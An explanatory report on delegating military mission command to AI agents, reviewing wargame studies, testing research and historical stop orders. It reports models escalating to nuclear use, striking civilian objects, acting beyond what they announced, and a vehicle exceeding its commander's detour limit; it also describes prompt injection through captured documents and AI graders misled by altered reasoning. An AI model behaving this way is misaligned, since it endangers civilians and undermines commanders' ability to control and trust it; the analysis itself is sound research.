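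Their mathematics comes from signal processing. They represent an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the mission's purpose, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, much as an equalizer adjusts bass and treble. The result, S(f), represents what the system does. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a military decision or how to choose the weights.

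A simpler calculation shows why the choice of weights matters. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagine a robotic vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery because enemy air defences have ruled out evacuation by air. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and the table adds invented numbers for each.

| Route | Minutes | Chance that the enemy detects the vehicle |
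|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 20 | 30% |
| Partly covered track | 30 | 10% |
| Hidden, steep path | 50 | 3% |

Suppose the vehicle chooses the route with the lowest value of

minutes + w × chance of detection,

where w is the delay in minutes that the commander would accept to avoid certain detection. The vehicle crosses the open ground if w is below 50 and takes the hidden path if w is above about 286. In between, it takes the track. Whoever sets w decides how much of a wounded soldier's time to trade for safety from attack. If a programmer does this months earlier, the commander may not know that anyone has made the choice. The number may also be wrong by the time it matters, for instance if the soldier starts bleeding again on the way.

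### Intent in ordinary language

A commander could instead explain the purpose, limits and priorities in ordinary language to an agent built on a language model. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The model takes the goal and the situation as input, breaks the goal into smaller ones, and uses tools such as databases and sensors to pursue them. It examines the results and repeats the process until it assesses that the goal has been met. It can also keep a record of what happened earlier and use it to change its plan.

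Davidovic gives the example of a commander who says during an operation that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. Older systems could search only for things someone had programmed or trained them to find. An agent could search the camera feeds for the colour of the hostage's clothes, and send another sensor if the feeds were inconclusive.

Suppose such an agent controls a dozen drones, some of them armed, and receives the purpose of B Company's mission:

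> Keep the enemy reserve away from the town until noon, while the rest of the battalion captures it.

The agent can choose where to watch the road, where to block it and how many drones to hold back. It also has to infer much that the sentence leaves out.

The agent must work out which losses are acceptable. Using up every drone by 0900 might stop the reserve but leave none for the brigade's attack the next day. Bringing down a cliff onto the road would save drones, but the brigade may need the road. A family may be sheltering in a farmhouse next to the best place for an ambush. The law of war limits the harm the agent may do to them, but applying the limit requires judging how much the ambush matters.

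The agent must also decide what counts as success. Three enemy trucks reaching the town at 1150 would break the order as written, and so would three tanks reaching it at 0900. But the trucks would probably make little difference, while the tanks could defeat the battalion.

The purpose may lapse before noon. If the battalion captures the town at 1000, it may still want the road closed against a counterattack. If it abandons the attack at 0900 and withdraws, the reserve no longer needs to be kept from the town, though someone may need to cover the withdrawal. With the radio dead, the agent would have to infer the withdrawal from seeing friendly vehicles drive away. An agent that went only by the clock would keep attacking for three more hours, until noon.

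A longer order could cover these cases, but not those that nobody foresaw. Even an explicit limit can be unclear, as Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle shows. Its commander chooses the partly covered track and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle is to "notify me with a recommendation". A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, detects that the message was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when a later message reaches him.

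Hepworth and colleagues treat this as good mission command, in which the vehicle exceeds a limit to serve the larger intent. But the order does not state whether the vehicle must wait for an answer, or what to do if it cannot report. In their story, the detour is harmless. If the commander had set the limit because another unit was about to mine the side roads, the same decision could have killed the patient. The vehicle also acts more freely when it loses contact, as the US Army expects its officers to do. This would matter a great deal if a commander were trying to call off an attack.

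### Whether ordinary language is too ambiguous

Freestone argues in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* that the main problem is ordinary language itself, so better models will not remove it. Words in ordinary language have several meanings, and speakers leave out whatever they expect listeners to know, whereas a programming language gives each expression one meaning and requires the programmer to spell out everything the computer needs. In an example Freestone borrows from the psychologist Steven Pinker, people who are told that Ralph is an elephant and that elephants have tusks conclude that Ralph has his own tusks, although the sentences don't rule out that all elephants share one set.

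Armies have tried for centuries to limit this problem by using standard vocabulary and fixed formats for orders and by reading messages back. Even so, vague orders contributed to disasters such as the charge of the Light Brigade. Freestone fears that an agent will lose more of the commander's intent when it turns an order into computer code or instructions for other machines. He would restrict agents to low-stakes office work, bar them from issuing orders and keep them from communicating with one another.

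Human officers have to cope with the same ambiguity. On the strict count, the captains in Shattuck and Woods's experiment matched their commander's intent only 34 per cent of the time. Freestone accepts that people misunderstand orders, but he would not accept the same level of risk from machines. Since ambiguous language affects both captains and AI agents, an army choosing between them still needs to know which makes more mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

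Programming languages don't remove the difficulty either. Corbett's drone has unambiguous instructions and would still fly past the tanks. Someone has to reconcile what a commander writes with what he wants. With a stored list, the staff must do this before launch, while a language-model agent can try to do it during the mission.

Part of Freestone's evidence is also out of date. He points to decades of failed attempts to program computers in ordinary language, but people now do this routinely, and Lacey reports that Anthropic's models write as much as 80 per cent of their own code. These models use context to guess what a request means, then run the program and correct it. Trial and error is harder in war, where an agent often can't undo its first attempt.

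Freestone's most practical remedy is the back-brief, in which a subordinate explains the order in his own words before carrying it out. AI could make back-briefs much more thorough. A commander could have his staff ask an agent 200 "what if" questions in an evening and correct the answers he disliked, which would be too much to ask of a tired captain. Freestone warns that a correct back-brief doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it.

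He is most convincing on deception. Language models receive orders and information through the same channel, so a sentence that an agent was only meant to read can work as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A captain may believe a forged radio message, but he would not obey an instruction found in a prisoner's notebook. An agent that reads captured documents might obey such an instruction, and could pass it on to other agents. An enemy who discovered wording that worked could try it on every copy of the model.

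### Which principles a machine can meet

An agent that understood its orders perfectly would meet only part of what mission command requires. Hepworth and colleagues revise R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether machines can satisfy the US Army's seven principles of mission command.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
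| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues base the four improved ratings largely on the story of the evacuation vehicle, in which they could assume its makers were as competent as they liked. They also acknowledge that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has settled what shared understanding would mean for the machine. The ratings are therefore better read as a list of things to build and test.

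The simple "yes" for competence also needs qualifying, because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks easier. Nichols mentions a model that completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds. As for risk acceptance, a machine may estimate the odds better than an officer, but it has nothing to lose, and the commander still accepts the risk.

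A captain who doubts that his commander will support him may be afraid to act. A machine has no career to protect and can use its initiative without that reassurance, so an army may not need this half of mutual trust. It still needs the other half, the commander's confidence in his subordinate.

Freestone argues that confidence in people depends partly on promises, guilt and the threat of punishment. A commander deciding whether to trust a machine can rely only on its record and what engineers can learn by inspecting it. Soldiers may also read too much into a machine's behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers may think it is loyal, when a quirk of its training makes it prefer a familiar signal.

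Matei and Reed note that mission command needs leaders with a common ethos, so that anyone who takes over can grasp the purpose at once. Copies of the same model would meet this need better than a group of officers, because a second copy with the same orders and records could replace the first almost perfectly. The copies would also share the same faults, but engineers who found one could correct it in every copy, which an army cannot do with its officers.

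### Who answers for a machine's choices

Nichols says that an agent cannot take responsibility for its actions. A commander can withdraw it from a mission, but it has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The person who fielded the agent remains responsible even when tasks are passed down the chain of command to it.

American policy is similar. The Department of Defense requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 places accountability for AI in the military chain of command. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders are "personally accountable" in a narrower sense, for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized surveillance. A draft law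 described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would have commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. NATO's principles, quoted by The Cove, also call for clear human responsibility.

These rules identify who is responsible, but that person may have had little influence on what the agent did. Davidovic thinks this problem rules out some uses of language-model agents, including combining intelligence and managing battles where lives are at stake. An agent turns the commander's intent into smaller goals, changes their order as events unfold and decides when to consult a person. Because its memory of earlier events affects its actions, it may act differently in two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or acted on information the observer didn't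 have.

Davidovic does not think that having a person approve the final strike solves this problem. She compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. She argues that human judgement has to be a meaningful part of the explanation for why a target was hit.

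Captains also reinterpret their orders and decide what to report, but a captain is a person, so someone's judgement still explains what happened even when the battalion commander's does not. Once an agent replaces the captain, the explanation has to come from the commander's intent, the limits he set and the work of the people who built and tested the agent. Davidovic doubts that these are close enough to the outcome to explain it. Hepworth and colleagues believe they can be, because a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment.

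How well a commander's intent explains a machine's decision probably depends on the decision. "Save the life, keep under cover and avoid delay" explains a 7 per cent detour fairly well. But if an agent hit a farmhouse with a family inside, "Keep the enemy reserve away from the town" does not explain why, unless somebody had told the agent how much harm to accept.

Better records would at least help investigators reconstruct such a decision. Nichols proposes year-long trials in which about six officers each command a unit of ten people and many agents. Each unit would record the model versions, the orders, the agents' instructions to one another and every human intervention. Although he is among the strongest advocates of having officers command agents, he would start with intelligence and cyber operations and exclude physical force.

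### How much choice fielded machines have

Most military drones leave far less to the machine. Corbett wrote in 2025 that all but a few needed a person to fly them, operate the camera or guide them onto the target. Armies fielded fewer autonomous systems, and these followed mission plans that they could not change without human input. Ukraine had also fielded armed drones that recognize targets, partly to overcome Russian jamming, though their full abilities were not public. The American vessel Sea Hunter has more freedom of movement. According to Nichols, it tracks submarines with sparse remote supervision and recently moved from prototype to fleet control.

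Whether any of these is a fully autonomous weapon depends partly on the definition. American policy defines autonomous weapons as those that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that picks out a tank and attacks it after losing contact with its operator could meet that test, even if a person chose the area and the type of target. Nevertheless, Hepworth and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it would be difficult to point to a successfully deployed, fully autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons with "agentic warfare". The known systems can choose a path or match an object to a description, but there is no public evidence that any of them decides whether its mission still serves the commander's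 purpose.

The Pentagon's Agent Network already uses AI agents to prepare options for commanders, but it is less clear how far such agents direct machines in the field. Davidovic finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs Lattice, a system from the company Anduril that connects thousands of sensors and weapons. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language by describing effects, constraints, timing and priorities.

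The U.S. military is also reorganizing its forces around such machines. Vincent (2026) reported on 30 September that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had unveiled a command to bring together and improve military drone operations (*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

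Giving each operator more drones may increase what people leave to machines as much as any new command would. Lacey cites a finding by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that one person could control 110 drones 97 per cent of the time. A supervisor who divided an hour equally among them would have about 33 seconds for each, so most of what a drone did would depend on instructions it already had.

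## How AI agents have behaved when tested in command roles

A supervisor with 33 seconds for each drone can correct very little during a mission, so an army needs to know beforehand how an agent will use its discretion. A good test of an agent replacing B Company's captain would measure four things.

| What to measure | In the Hill 60 example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent do what its commander would have wanted when the plan fails? | The bridge is gone, and the agent chooses between the ford, the near bank and waiting | Comparisons of models with human experts |
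| Does it keep to its limits? | It holds fire when an ambush would kill the family in the farmhouse | A benchmark of legal and moral limits |
| Does it coordinate with others? | It finds out whether C Company is using the ford | Comparisons of agent teams on civilian tasks |
| Does it halt when the purpose is met or lost? | It stops attacking when the battalion withdraws | Counts of how often models back down without being told to |

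The evidence is weakest for the first and last questions. The main wargames cast language models as national leaders or their advisers, and national leaders have no commander who can tell them to stop.

### The same crisis for models and experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how national security experts and two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, responded to the same fictional crisis. Both models are now several generations old. An early version of the study covers 107 experts in 21 teams. The experts advised the US president during a standoff near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and a large number of small Chinese militia vessels. Over two moves, they chose from 21 actions and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Before the second move, they learned that the weapon had killed Chinese militia members. The language models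 simulated teams of six and their discussions, in 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose 13 of the 21 actions, and the same was true of GPT-4 for 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, however, the comparison could easily have missed real differences. On the first move, the models were more likely to escalate than the experts. GPT-3.5 also tended to let the new weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 tended to use it only for finding targets.

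In a side experiment that comes closer to testing commander's intent, the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. With these priorities added, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100, and GPT-4 chose each of two "hold fire" options in about 24 fewer. The models may have been following the president's ranking, since avoiding escalation came last. But unlike the battalion commanders in Shattuck and Woods's experiment, nobody playing the president judged whether the recommendations matched what he had wanted.

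The models also failed to reflect differences between people. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. An agent with this fault would serve a commander poorly if his appetite for risk differed from the average, because it would treat his intent the same as any other commander's.

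### Legal and moral limits

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models stay within limits that apply to every commander. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 directed nations through 90 simulated crises in three regions, choosing targets over many turns. The study counted attacks on civilian objects, which the law of war prohibits, and on objects with both civilian and military uses. It also scored how much civilian harm each model would accept.

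All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so an army's choice of model also affects how much legal risk it takes. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test of only the first few turns would have missed.

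The tested models were general-purpose and had not been adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a military version would behave. An army could block some of these strikes with separate software that checks each target against a list of protected sites. Such a filter would do less about the rising tolerance for harm, because many of the choices behind it may be lawful individually.

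### How often models back down

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender, through conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options without numbers. Occasionally, the software replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

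The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but chose none of them in 329 turns. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times (6.9 per cent of their actions). After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents generated by the software escalated its chosen action.

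GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak on Payne's scale of violence, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. Military plans often include deadlines, so an agent that seems cautious in an open-ended test may behave very differently in an operation.

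Payne also looked for signs that models recognized the culminating point, Clausewitz's term for the moment when an attacker should stop because he will lose his advantage by going further. The models more often kept going. Claude sometimes reasoned well about consolidating its gains, and in one game it de-escalated after recognizing that both sides were mistaking defensive moves for preparations to attack.

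Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once it was using nuclear threats and weapons, most of its actions went further than it had announced. It was deceiving an enemy, which is legitimate in war. The same method would be useful in military tests, where a tester could compare what an agent tells its own commander with what it then does.

Payne's games don't test whether models obey a stop order, because nobody could give one. The games also had winners and losers, so making concessions probably hurt a model's chances of winning. League and Dawson suggested in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026) that a goal like winning may cause the escalation.

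League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players on both sides. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

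League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say the results cannot settle the cause. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose earlier essay League and Dawson were answering, blame training data that contains far more writing about coercion than about de-escalation.

The dispute matters for mission command because a commander's intent is also an explicit objective. If League and Dawson are right, an agent that is cautious when left to itself could become aggressive once a commander gives it a purpose. The remedy would then depend largely on how the commander writes the intent, including its limits and the conditions for stopping. If the aggression comes from training, better wording would probably help less, and the army would need a different model.

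League and Dawson propose an experiment that would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary only whether the game sets the goal and whether players choose from a menu. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, each of the four combinations would get 75, enough to estimate a rate of nuclear use near 50 per cent to within about 11 percentage points. A natural addition for military use would be a version in which Red receives an objective and a condition for ending the attack.

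### Good stories and broken rules

An agent also has to keep track of what it can do. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a trial in Norway in November 2025 that used the wargame *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. In the first phase, AI played a complete game alone and gave a coherent account of the war, but it made critical mistakes in following the game's procedures. In the second phase, people and AI played together, and the AI was good at teaching the rules but less good at applying them accurately. The organizers then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

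The announcement doesn't include error rates or model names, so the size of the improvement can't be determined. The type of failure still matters because a commander who reads an agent's report sees the agent's account of events without seeing the steps it took. A report that the company crossed the river at 0600 can be well written even if the agent moved the company through a minefield to get there.

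American officers had a similar experience at the US Army War College in July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that asked Donovan, a planning system running GPT-4o, for a plan early in a game about the Pacific. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. The college also found in its experiments that language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering earlier material.

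Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that the design of such models prevents them from reasoning about unprecedented situations. Their evidence is an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack in which the model never suggested that Taiwan might matter. The students didn't either, so the exercise doesn't show a weakness specific to machines. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from a model released in 2024. The errors in calculation and memory are better established, though engineers can reduce them by connecting a model to a calculator, a map database and a stored record of its orders.

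In a different set of games, League and Dawson observed a failure that may be harder to fix. Their AI players refought the Napoleonic wars, and France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This was scripted execution, although nobody had ordered the invasion and the script presumably came from the history in the model's training data. Military test scenarios that resemble famous battles could therefore make an agent look more competent than it is. League and Dawson suggest starting from the exact historical record and changing it step by step to find when the model stops repeating history.

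### Teams with and without a coordinator

When several agents work together, someone has to decide whether one should direct the others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralized team, a coordinator divides the task, assigns the parts and checks the results. A decentralized team has no leader, and its members debate with one another. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without checking them. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets members talk to each other.

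The revised study covers 260 combinations of team, task and model, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every team arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. All six sets of tasks were civilian software tasks. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for five of the six sets.

| Task | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
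| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63 | 62 | 66 | 56 |
| Planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 | 17 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 49 | 44 |

On the sixth, which involved working at a computer's command line, the centralized teams did worse than a single agent (28 per cent against 34), and the independent teams did about as well as a single agent (35 per cent).

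Teams did best at financial analysis because its parts can be done separately. One agent can study regulation while another reads company filings, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, so dividing the work only added messages. One team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do the whole job in three steps. The most robust result was that extra agents rarely helped where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

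These tasks have tentative military parallels. Searching ten valleys for rocket launchers resembles the financial task, while a river crossing resembles the crafting task because engineers must follow the assault troops and tanks must follow the engineers. But teams and single agents had equal computing budgets, so each team member could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. An army in a hurry might be willing to use ten times the computing to get an answer sooner.

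The study also doesn't compare mission command with detailed command. The coordinator in a centralized team assigns parts of the task and checks the results, but the other agents still choose their own steps, as B Company's captain does under a mission order. The independent agents are more like captains who can't reach anyone because of jamming, and they did worst on five of the six sets of tasks. This fits the result for jammed links between subordinates in the simple model of delegation.

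When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams on the web task, teams with strong subordinates and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak subordinates and a strong coordinator. This suggests that competence matters more in subordinates than in the coordinator.

### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8 and centralized teams by 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra work errors caused, based on the record of each run, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. On average, independent agents failed 63 per cent of the time, only 1.2 times the 53 per cent rate for single agents. The amplification figures also did not significantly predict success after the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

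The coordinator still seems to have been useful as a check. In 8.3 per cent of cases, agents in centralized teams forgot a fact they had already established, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent agents. Giving agents more ways to communicate did not always help them work together, since hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralized teams.

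*From Spark to Fire* (2026) points to the opposite danger. It models an error like an infection. In each round, an agent that believes something false may pass it on at a rate β, and agents correct the error at a rate δ. The error grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ,

where A records who sends messages to whom and ρ(A) is a number that rises with how well connected the agents are. For a coordinator who exchanges messages with four subordinates, ρ(A) is 2. If the agents correct 30 per cent of false beliefs in each round, an error spreads when β is above 15 per cent. In experiments, errors quickly took over teams built around a hub and built up more slowly in decentralized ones.

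The two studies are probably compatible. A coordinator can catch a subordinate's mistake before it spreads, but if the coordinator makes or accepts a mistake, every agent receives it from the source they trust most. A centralized team would then make fewer errors in total but have more trouble with the errors that reach its coordinator. An army with one shared model faces much the same trade-off. Testers could measure this by planting the same false report first with a subordinate and then with the coordinator, and counting how many agents act on it each time.

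### What military tests cannot yet measure

The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing for Agent Network. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods could provide that testing. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They ran no trials of their own and based their conclusions on public documents and on reasoning about how agents work.

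The gap in testing most relevant to mission command is that testers have no accepted way to tell an agent's initiative from a misunderstanding. Suppose an agent pulls its drones back from the road. It may have seen the battalion withdraw and correctly concluded that its task was over, or it may have misread the order. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases. Researchers have proposed measures of whether an agent still pursues its original goal, but none has become standard.

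An agent's written reasons could help testers, but Richard and colleagues warn against relying on another AI model to grade them. In one experiment they cite, changing an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the grader's false positives by as much as 90 per cent. Checks on particular actions are more dependable. For instance, a tester can require that the agent never fire outside its boundary, and build software that blocks any attempt to do so.

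An agent that remembers earlier missions may behave differently from when it passed its test, even though its version number hasn't changed. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested agent, giving it a sample of the orders and reports that the fielded agent receives, and looking for differences in how the two behave. They also want tests of whether a correction reaches every agent that has relied on the old information, because an agent can keep acting on that information until the correction reaches it.

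Testing each agent separately is not enough either. In another experiment, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe answers 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time on its own. Comparisons of whole teams need many runs, because seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported gains smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. By that standard, the two-point difference between centralized and decentralized teams in financial analysis means little, but the 28-point gain over a single agent is much harder to attribute to such variation.

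Richard and colleagues consider human supervision the largest gap. Armies promise that a person will oversee their agents, but testers lack criteria for how much that person must understand, how many agents one person can watch and how much time a person needs to step in. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject an agent's advice and why, since an operator who approves almost everything is in effect letting the agent decide.

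### An experiment with captains and agents

None of these studies repeats Shattuck and Woods's design with AI subordinates, although it would answer the first question in the table directly. Their results for captains already provide a rough human baseline. A new version could work as follows:

1. Battalion commanders write an order with their intent, and captains and AI agents receive the same order and background documents.
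2. The researchers write reports of unexpected events. Some block the mission, some make it easier than expected, and some show that the battalion has already achieved its purpose or abandoned it.
3. Each commander writes down what he would want before he sees any answers. A second commander, who has read the same order, does the same, to show how often two experienced officers agree.
4. The captains and agents state what they would do and why. An editor puts all the answers into the same format, so that the commander cannot tell which came from a machine.
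5. The commander judges whether each answer fits his intent, and separate judges mark the answers that were right only by luck.

Researchers could vary the conditions that mattered in the wargames. Half the orders could include a deadline, and half could state when to stop. The radio could work in some cases, to test whether agents ask when they should, and in others a stop order could arrive late or contradict what the agent can see.

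The 32 answers that Shattuck and Woods had would be too few to compare agents with captains. Suppose captains match their commander's intent 34 per cent of the time, as they did on the strict count, and agents match it 50 per cent of the time. Researchers would need about 145 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Fifteen commanders could judge them all if each read about 20, but answers judged by the same commander are not fully independent, so a careful study would need more. Running one agent a thousand times on the same order would not solve this, because it would show precisely how that agent responds to that order but not how it handles other commanders and plans.

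## How human armies have stopped, or failed to stop, their offensives

No army has publicly had to recall an attack run by AI agents, but human armies have often tried to call off offensives. A stop order, which halts or calls off an operation already under way, has to get through five steps:

1. Someone with the authority to stop the operation decides to stop it.
2. The order reaches the units.
3. The officers who receive it believe that it is genuine and that it still applies to them.
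4. They obey it.
5. Their units can physically break off.

In the Hill 60 example, the battalion commander might decide at 0900 to abandon the attack on the town. If the radio is dead, the order fails at the second step. It fails at the third if B Company's captain suspects the order is forged, or thinks the commander would reconsider if told that the company was 50 metres from the crest. Even if the captain believes the order, he may ignore it, or try to obey and find that he can't bring two platoons back down an open slope in daylight.

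To use invented numbers, if each of the five steps had a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the order would stop one company only 59 per cent of the time. The last four steps also have to work separately for each unit. If each of four companies independently had an 80 per cent chance of completing those steps, all four would stop only 41 per cent of the time. Jamming that cut off every company at once would change the result, but an order that has to work for many units can easily fail for one.

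Historians write more about disputed or botched halts than about armies that stopped when ordered to. The cases below therefore help explain how stop orders fail, but they can't show how often.

### The Marne, 1914

In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium and France in a preset offensive, meaning that planners had fixed its aims, sequence and timing in advance. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, nephew of the Moltke who had urged commanders to order no more than necessary, directed it from a distance. According to HistoryNet, he had said before the war that his generals needed only to be "informed about the intentions" of the high command, and that a visiting officer could do this orally. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* notes that he had no personal contact with his army commanders between 2 August and 11 September.

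By early September 1914, Moltke's headquarters was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from the German First Army near Paris. As the British officer Edmonds recounts in *The Hentsch Inquiry* (1922, reprinted 2024), Moltke could reach that army only by wireless, which took eight to twelve hours, or by sending an officer in a car. On 5 September he ordered it to turn and face Paris. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, an intelligence chief on Moltke's staff, delivered the order and added that the army could carry it out "at complete leisure". But the First Army's commander, Alexander von Kluck, kept going south.

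Three days later, a gap of about 50 kilometres separated the First and Second Armies, and British troops were marching into it. Moltke sent Hentsch out again, with oral instructions that historians still dispute. Hentsch said Moltke had authorized him to order a general retreat if necessary. According to a 1917 inquiry, he was only to direct the armies on the right so as to close the gap, and only if they had already begun to fall back. In *The Marne, 1914* (2009), the historian Holger Herwig finds Hentsch's version more likely. Herwig adds that Hentsch regretted having nothing in writing and expected to become the scapegoat.

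Hentsch found no cause for alarm at the first three armies he visited. At the Second Army that evening, its commander, Karl von Bülow, described his position as dangerous, and someone called his exhausted force "cinders". Hentsch replied that the First Army had to pull back and that he had full authority to order it. At 9:02 the next morning, Bülow announced that his own army was retreating. He had not consulted Moltke or Kluck, although Kluck's headquarters was less than 60 kilometres away and a telephone section that could have laid a line was idle. Hentsch then drove to the First Army and ordered it back in the name of the Supreme Command. Its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, objected strongly, but the army withdrew.

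The order reached Kluck's First Army and took effect, but it is hard to say who made the decision, because Hentsch and Bülow could each blame the other and Moltke could blame both. The inquiry cleared Hentsch because the Second Army was already retreating when he gave his order. But Bülow had started that retreat after an evening of hearing from Hentsch that the First Army must withdraw.

The third step depended on custom and on Kuhl's trust in Hentsch. German staff officers had long given orders in their chief's name, which made it less strange for a lieutenant colonel to order an army to retreat. Kuhl had also been Hentsch's superior and trusted him. He might not have been persuaded by the same unwritten message from an officer he didn't know.

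Delegation made this halt confused, but it also made it possible, because Bülow could stop his own army without waiting for the high command in Luxembourg. Herwig thinks he should not have stopped, since the enemy had made no major breakthrough, while other scholars consider the retreat sound. Kuhl and Kluck both had reputations to protect in their later accounts. Pohlmann (2017), in *Kuhl, Hermann Joseph von*, reports that Kuhl claimed an attack would have saved the situation. Kluck insisted, in the memoir excerpted in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne*, that the high command had imposed the retreat on him.

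The French commander, Joseph Joffre, had called off a failed offensive of his own two weeks earlier. After losing the Battle of the Frontiers, he withdrew his armies in good order and moved troops by rail from his right wing to Paris. He sent his army commanders hundreds of personal messages and visited them constantly. When General Charles Lanrezac refused an order to counterattack, Joffre drove about 190 kilometres to Lanrezac's headquarters, ready to dismiss him. By his own count, Joffre removed two army commanders, ten corps commanders and 38 division commanders.

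Joffre's example suggests that close control helps an army change course. But he was fighting in his own country, where he could use the railways and telephones, and his armies had just lost badly. A beaten general is probably easier to persuade to stop attacking than one who has advanced to within 30 kilometres of Paris.

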